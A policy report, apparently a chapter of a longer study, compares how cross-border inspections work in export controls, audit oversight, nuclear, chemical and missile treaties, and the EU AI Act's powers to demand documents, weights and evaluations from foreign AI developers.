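Inspecting chips in person would not reveal who uses them remotely. A Chinese developer can rent computing power in a Singapore data centre and use it over the internet while every server stays in its place. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict this kind of access. Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had been suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers. The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,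 according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). To check compliance, officers will have to read customer contracts and usage records as well as count machines, and the customer named in a contract may be another front company.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that advanced chips should have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported, which could make it possible to locate them without sending anyone. One such mechanism would measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending the message, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there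 and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy.

BIS could run such a test on thousands of chips every day without a visa or an appointment with the Chinese commerce ministry. However, someone who extracted the secret key could answer the test from another machine, and the test would not show who was using the chip or for what.

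### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit files

Since 2002, American law has required any accounting firm that audits a company listed on a US stock exchange to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, question the auditors and read their working papers, which record the evidence they gathered, the tests they ran and the reasons for their conclusions. If a company reported a surge in sales, for instance, the inspectors want to know whether the auditors confirmed the sales with customers or relied on the company's paperwork.

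China denied the PCAOB access to these files for more than a decade. It argued that inspections by a foreign authority would infringe its sovereignty and that the files might contain state secrets. In 2013 the two sides agreed to share documents for particular investigations, but this did not lead to regular inspections. Even so, Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed that staff had invented sales worth about $300 million. The scandal helped build support in Congress for a tougher law.

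The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government kept the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. A company could not avoid a ban by cooperating on its own, because its auditor still needed Beijing's permission to hand over the files. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The SEC then began publishing the names of companies at risk, eventually including Alibaba.

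In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB alone would decide which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and could interview anyone involved in the audits. They could read some information, such as personal data, only on site and could not copy it. The Chinese securities regulator said in its own announcement that the documents would pass through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. Beijing had given up control over what inspectors could see, but auditors would be less likely to reveal problems at state-owned clients with Chinese officials present.

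More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had received complete access. Its reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits, and in seven of them the inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. About 40% of all the audits that the PCAOB inspected worldwide in 2022 had this failing. The companies' accounts may still have been accurate. The inspectors reviewed only eight audits and did not choose them at random, so the results do not establish that Chinese audits are generally worse. They do show that serious faults had gone undiscovered at two large firms during the years without inspections.

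The inspectors may also have arrived too late to see some of the most sensitive files. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of the listing and the small volume of trading. After they left, the PCAOB would have no right to inspect their later audits.

The delisting threat has no end date. In December 2022, Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. If China obstructs inspections again, the PCAOB can immediately issue a new finding and restart the two-year count.

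### Which kind of check an AI developer would need

An end-use check has a definite answer, and the chance that a visit will detect missing equipment is simple to calculate. Suppose a data centre should hold 1,000 servers but 50 are gone. An officer who picks 60 of the 1,000 serial numbers at random and looks for those machines has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The officer needs to see the machines but does not need to understand the company's business, so a government can permit the visit while giving away few secrets.

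No such calculation exists for an audit file. The inspector has to judge whether the auditor's decisions were reasonable on the evidence available at the time, which requires the whole file. If the home government could remove pages, it might remove the ones that showed the auditor's doubts. This is why it was so important to the PCAOB to see complete working papers and choose freely which audits to inspect, and why Beijing found the agreement so much harder to accept than a visit to a warehouse.

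A check on a developer's chips would resemble the work of BIS, but most of what a safety regulator wants to know is closer to the contents of an audit file. The regulator might ask why the company considered a model safe enough to release, which test results worried its staff, and whether managers overruled them. An inspector would need to read internal discussions and talk to the people who took part. The PCAOB's terms would suit this work well. Under them, an AI inspector could choose which model releases to examine, see the complete record of each, and read the most sensitive technical details on site without copying them.

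AI inspectors would be at a serious disadvantage to inspectors of company audits because they may have fewer records to read. Auditors must document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to follow it and keep the papers for seven years, but engineers may settle a question about a model's safety in a meeting or a chat that nobody saves. A right to read developers' files is of little use unless the regulator also ensures that developers keep them.

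A regulator would also need a way to obtain the other government's consent, and the American methods are hard for other countries to copy. The United States controlled goods that Chinese companies needed and a stock market where they wanted to raise money. It set a date when companies would lose access, and it aimed this threat at companies that could lobby Beijing. It also let Chinese officials arrange or attend the checks, which made it easier for Beijing to agree. The EU can threaten a Californian developer's European sales, but it cannot cut off the company's main source of capital. Even the United States would have little leverage over a Chinese developer that raised its money in Hong Kong and trained its models on Chinese chips.

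Consent also came slowly. The audit agreement came 20 months after the delisting law, and the first inspection reports came nine months after that. An AI developer can release several new models in that time.

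## Inspections by treaty: nuclear, chemical and missile agreements

A government that signs an inspection treaty agrees in advance to visits it may later not want. Inspectors then don't have to negotiate each visit, unlike American export officers in China, although a government can still break its promise. Three treaty systems offer the most experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its 193 member states have given up chemical weapons. Under New START, a treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, American and Russian officers counted each other's long-range missiles and the warheads on them.

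In each system the inspected government first declares what it has, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

| Step | Nuclear material (IAEA) | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Missiles (New START) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All nuclear material; in many countries also related research and manufacturing | Weapons stocks and certain chemical plants | Missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads |
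| Routine visit | Measure material, check seals and cameras | Compare a plant with its declaration | 18 a year by each side |
| Visit on suspicion | Access within 24 hours, where the country has accepted it | Challenge inspection at any site | None |
| Judgement | Board of 35 states | Executive Council of 41 states | Each government for itself |
| Consequence | Report to the UN Security Council | Loss of membership rights, referral to the UN | Countermeasures or withdrawal |

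### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. Each plant measures its stock and lists the type, quantity, form and location of the material, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). The IAEA then compares what should be there with what is:

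material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If it measures 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a measurement error of 0.5% would explain the gap, so this result alone would not cause alarm. Large plants are harder to check. At one that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and use cameras to monitor storage areas, to help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

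The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Inspectors visit more often when the material could be turned into a weapon more quickly. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within one month if enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb goes missing.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found the declared nuclear material in place, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, attribute the failure to detect the programme mainly to the inspectors' limited legal powers. Iraq's safeguards agreement, based on a 1972 model, in effect confined them to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about the rest of the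 country. According to a 1991 IAEA record, Iraq had also produced and separated undeclared plutonium inside facilities under inspection. The full programme became known only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

Since then, inspectors have distinguished between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by weighing the declared plutonium, but this cannot test completeness because any undeclared plutonium would be somewhere else.

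The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to accept. A country that accepts it reports on its wider nuclear industry, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site. They may also ask to visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and may wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium or plutonium. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives the notice period for these visits as 24 hours, or sometimes two hours. The IAEA made 183 such visits in 2018, out of 3,011 total checks.

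Countries that wanted stronger inspections had to compromise with countries worried about the cost to their industries. The IAEA had proposed that governments report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text requires governments to report only exports and does not provide for systematic verification.

Where the protocol applies, the IAEA looks for contradictions among declarations, its own findings, satellite images, trade data and published research. It may eventually conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, which it calls the "broader conclusion". By June 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to a statement by the EU (2026). For a country without the protocol, it concludes only that the declared material remains in peaceful use.

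Iran is the best test of what these powers can achieve. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors made short-notice visits to three undeclared places, and the IAEA reports that they found man-made uranium particles at each. The particles were strong evidence of undeclared activity, but the IAEA then spent years asking Iran to explain them.

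Inspectors lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists 440 kg of highly enriched uranium among the unverified material. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a small fraction of that amount within one month.

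The countries with the most AI developers have largely exempted themselves from nuclear inspection. The United States and China are two of the five recognised nuclear powers, where the IAEA inspects only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All five accepted at least some of the measures in the Additional Protocol, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the other states would have approved it if they had not. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those covering their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would leave out the companies that most governments want to inspect.

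### Chemical plants, and the inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of private factories that make ordinary products such as pesticides and plastics. Governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection to check the declarations. Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. They covered weapons sites and over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The society describes these routine visits as cooperative.

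The treaty binds governments, which then have to impose its requirements on their companies. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (1999) sets out how challenge inspections apply to private sites, and the government can seek a warrant if an owner refuses entry. An AI treaty could reach OpenAI or DeepSeek in the same way, through a law passed by each company's home government.

Routine visits cannot find an undeclared weapons plant, so any member state may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes the procedure. The accusing state names the country, the site and the suspected violation. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. If it does not, the inspected country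 has no right to refuse. The team may include any number of inspectors and has up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. The accusing state may also send an observer.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither asked for an inspection. Tucker gives several reasons. A request could expose the spies or intercepted calls behind the accusation, and the accused might retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. Inspectors are also unlikely to find anything as conclusive as a filled shell. A visit that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and could weaken the threat of later inspections.

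A powerful ally may also shield a state from inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states have not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. Syria, which Russia supported, is the obvious case. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up disarmament specialist Paul Walker's question of why the Americans, if they knew enough to bomb those sites, did not ask the OPCW to inspect them.

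The OPCW did investigate in Syria, but through fact-finding missions that its director-general set up with Syria's agreement. These missions gathered evidence of chemical attacks without any state having to make a formal accusation. Member states later suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. It is hard to know whether the unused challenge inspection has deterred anyone. A state planning to cheat in the 1990s had to take the threat seriously, but it must be much weaker after almost three decades without a request.

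### Eighteen inspections a year under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number.

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers, where inspectors could count warheads. The other eight were "Type Two" visits to sites that held only non-deployed weapons. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had allowed 28 inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one Type One visit covered what had taken two inspections under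 START I.

New START had no equivalent of the challenge inspection. If American officials suspected a hidden missile site, they had to rely on satellites, which both sides had promised not to interfere with, or raise the matter in a joint commission. No outside body or vote could settle a dispute.

The system worked well for nine years. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All of them took place before the two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, so they must have used almost all of their joint quota of 36 a year until then. The United States gave notice of a visit on 8 August 2022, and Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection the next day, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its own inspectors from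 making visits in return. The United States denied this and in January 2023 declared Russia in breach. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, complaining of American hostility over Ukraine, but Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

The United States then knew less and less about Russia's nuclear force. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia was probably still under the limit at the end of that year, but could not verify the exact number without inspections. Two years later, the department could give no details of Russia's totals in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Analysts can still count missile silos from satellite images, but they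 can't tell how many warheads are inside a missile.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States had not replied. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that a Kremlin spokesman said in late September that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday". According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the Russian, Chinese and American presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This agreement falls far short of allowing inspections to resume.

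### Answering the inspector without revealing the secret

Governments let these inspectors into some of their most secret sites because the rules allowed the host government to hide a great deal. Under managed access, the government being inspected may shield secrets as long as it still answers the inspector's question.

Under New START, for example, an American team arrives in Russia at short notice and names a missile base to inspect. At the base, the team learns how many warheads each missile is supposed to carry and chooses one missile to check. Each warhead sits in its own re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it on its way back through the atmosphere. The Russian crew covers the cones before the Americans look, but must leave the number of cones obvious. The Americans can then check the declared number for that missile without learning the shape of a Russian warhead.

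Inspecting one missile revealed little about several hundred, but the Russians did not know in advance which one the Americans would choose. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections a year would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation, and about a 96% chance over three years. If it had done so on only 2% of its missiles, the chance in one year would have been about 18%. The inspections were much better at catching large violations than small ones.

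Sometimes an inspector has to measure the secret object itself, so covering it is not enough. Plutonium gives off radiation that can identify it, but a full reading would also reveal details of a warhead's design. An information barrier solves this by placing a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer compares the reading with agreed thresholds and turns on a green or a red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed such a system between 1996 and 2002. It would have tested whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether it exceeded an agreed amount, but the governments never put the system into use.

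Both sides must trust the sealed computer. The host worries that it secretly records the full reading, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. They can build several identical units and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. When the OPCW analyzes chemical samples, its instruments can similarly report only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, which protects a company's other formulas. For AI, a similar device might run an agreed test on a secret model and report only whether the model passed.

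Managed access also depends on how people behave during a visit. British officials practised challenge inspections at their own government sites, and one of them told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access. Hosts did best when they were open about everything that was not secret, because inspectors then trusted them more when they withheld something. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led.

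### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter inspections?

If governments accepted stricter inspections for more dangerous technologies, advocates of AI inspections could hope to win them by proving that AI is dangerous. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 31 arms control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of checking methods and the depth of inspectors' access had the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover had weights of 1.5 each. The independence of inspectors and the rules on satellites and similar surveillance had lower weights.

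| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet medium-range missiles | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.8 |
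| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions, yet their treaty has no inspections. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret programme to the outside world. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand strict checks on the other.

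This reading is plausible, but the study cannot prove it. The researchers did the work at a two-day event, chose the weights themselves, and did not measure political conditions separately. Some scores are also odd. The Antarctic Treaty scores lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it lets observers enter any station at any time. The scores reflect what governments agreed to, not what they later did, so New START ranks second even though it had no inspections after March 2020.

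For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events, but think deep access to systems and training data will be much harder to obtain and justify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used 33 treaties from the same database, make a more ambitious proposal for a new international inspectorate. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Creating a new inspectorate is about ten times as common in treaties among many countries as in treaties between two. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This addresses the main weakness of the chemical system, but a large, innocent new data centre could also trigger an inspection. Someone would still have to set the threshold,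 and powerful governments would try to influence it.

Krawec took a more practical approach and looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses, which vary in difficulty. For example, a shared database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments would be fairly easy to build, because it needs nobody's consent. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check it by hand. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers, such as reports of incidents and safety test results, as moderately feasible. Krawec gives a low rating to a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the nuclear inventory, because no international body has the power to demand it.

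The easiest of these tools would also provide the weakest evidence. A public database may reveal contradictions in a company's account, but it contains only published information. Voluntary reports leave out whatever the company prefers not to disclose. With a hardware list, inspectors could enter a building and check the equipment against the list. Krawec, like the IAEA, therefore recommends combining sources so that each can expose errors in the others.

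### Chips resemble uranium more than weights do

Advanced AI chips share some of the properties that make it possible to control nuclear material. They are physical, expensive and countable, and few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, while the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The paper assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, but acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for controlling AI through chips. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared data centres, the same kind of problem they faced in Iraq.

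Counting chips does not show what they were used for. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, as inspectors found in Iran, but a chip used to train a dangerous model looks exactly like one used to forecast the weather. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an inspector who finds a nerve agent such as sarin in a factory can usually call it a violation, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge what a model can do.

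Nuclear-style inspection suits model weights even less well. Material accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall. A thief or dishonest employee can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Copying a two-terabyte model over a data-centre connection of 100 gigabits a second takes less than three minutes. Inspectors could check who had access to the weights and whether the logs recorded a large transfer, but a stock count could not prove that only one copy existed.

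Short-notice inspections could also be too slow for AI. In a chemical challenge inspection, the host country may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Chemical residues are hard to remove completely in that time, but an AI company could delete its training logs in minutes. An AI treaty would need to allow much shorter notice or require companies to store records where they could not alter them.

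Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it may seem. Most of the chemical industry is private, and its plants are inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant in Utah that belonged to Hercules, an American company, while about thirty Americans watched a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. But missile makers depended on government contracts, whereas AI developers mostly serve private customers and have competitors who would pay a great deal for the information an inspector might see.

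Inspectors might be tempted to join those competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would probably have to recruit people for a few years at a time and bar them from taking jobs with the companies they had inspected.

The treaties also took a long time to negotiate. Detailed work on the chemical convention began in Geneva in 1980, but governments signed it only in 1993, after the end of the Cold War broke the deadlock, and it took effect in 1997. Talks on START I began in 1982, and the treaty took effect in 1994. After the discovery in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's members needed six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and by March 2009 only 90 states had brought it into force. New START took only about a year to negotiate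 because the negotiators could adapt procedures that both militaries had used for 15 years. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it took effect the following February.

AI negotiators have no such procedures to adapt, but governments could develop some before agreeing on a treaty. By 2002, at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections. A government could run a similar exercise at a data centre on its territory, with its own officials playing the foreign inspectors, to find out which records inspectors would need and which secrets the company could protect.

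## What AI laws in force let a regulator demand from a foreign developer

Even without an inspection treaty, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from AI developers in any country, examine their models, have models withdrawn from the EU market and fine the companies. It uses these powers through its AI Office. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, from an AI system built on it, such as ChatGPT. The Commission has different powers over each, and the biggest difference is whether officials can enter a building.

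### Why a company with no European office is covered

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is located, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there as part of its business, even free of charge. The Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering a model through an online programming interface (API), a public repository or a chatbot on a website. A developer in Hangzhou with no European employees is therefore covered once it offers its chatbot to Europeans. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to explicitly exclude use in the EU in their contracts.

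Covered developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify it of those models, test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling its training data would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

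Before a company outside the EU places a model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative inside the EU. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the representative must check that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and must keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. The documentation covers the model's design and size, where its training data came from, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a model with systemic risk, it also describes the developer's safety tests and their results. The Commission can therefore ask the representative for a basic account of how a foreign developer trained its model, but the representative does not have to hold the weights, source code or training logs.

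A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office a useful warning, but the developer chooses and pays the representative, which knows mainly what the developer has shared with it. The Commission cannot fine the representative in the developer's place, because the Act's fines for models apply only to the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

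### From a request to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation it has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

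The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and the Commission confirmed them publicly within days. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office expected developers to have worked out which rules applied to them, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents such developers, so he knows the requests first-hand, but his clients have an interest in how people see those requests. The August requests were a general check on compliance, whereas the October ones to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's break-ins.

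The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may make it harder for the Commission to fine a developer that did not reply. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, uses "simple request" for one that a company does not have to answer, although a false answer can lead to a fine. That definition covers AI systems, while Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between optional and mandatory requests. A developer that ignored the August letter therefore risked a fine. But the Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently, and the developer could argue that the title led it to think a reply was optional.

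The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, without first requesting documents. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

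Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, to act against a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that fails to carry them out. A developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for refusing information or blocking an evaluation at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's other rules on models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for refusing information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which the Act does not support. Those figures match the ceiling in Article 99 for giving authorities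 misleading information about AI systems. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that refusal is punishable on its own, as it is under the American rule on drug factories that turn inspectors away.

For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with sales below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose the fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

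The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers often. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus gave the office more work by putting it in charge of many AI systems as well. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

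### What the Commission may ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) interprets this broadly. Access may include:

- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it
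- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each decision requesting access must specify the components, the technical means and the deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed. Without one, a developer could formally comply but provide a connection too slow to run thousands of tests in a reasonable time.

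The Commission may even require the developer to switch off logging that would record what its evaluators do. A developer that saw the test questions in its logs might train its model to answer them well, or learn which dangers worried the regulator. But logging also helps protect against theft. Without it, if weights leaked during an evaluation, the developer would find it harder to tell whether an evaluator or an outside hacker had taken them. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them against cyberattacks, so a company could reasonably object to giving anyone unrecorded access to its weights. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation, and the two sides will probably argue about what is necessary.

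The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and follow security rules, and the developer may object to an appointment. Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many qualified people will have worked for a developer, so requiring strict independence would leave the Commission with even fewer to choose from.

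Developers may also worry about who else will see their secrets. If the Commission brings a case against one company using documents from another, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file. They must keep it confidential and cannot be employees of the accused company at the time. If they join that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document or black out part of it.

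These rules let the Commission obtain far more than it could through voluntary requests. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. But an evaluation under Article 92 covers only the model concerned. To see emails about a decision to release it, the Commission would have to use Article 91, and neither article expressly allows it to question unwilling employees.

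### Can officials enter the building?

The AI Act gives officials no power to enter a developer's premises to inspect a general-purpose AI model. The Digital Omnibus created a power of entry only for AI systems. That power covers most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Omnibus amendments, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, change nothing between Articles 77 and 95, so the Commission's powers over models, in Articles 88 to 94, remain the same.

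| Power | Models (Articles 91–93 and 101) | AI systems supervised by the AI Office (Articles 75a–75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access to the technology | Yes, including weights and source code | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
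| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same for most violations |
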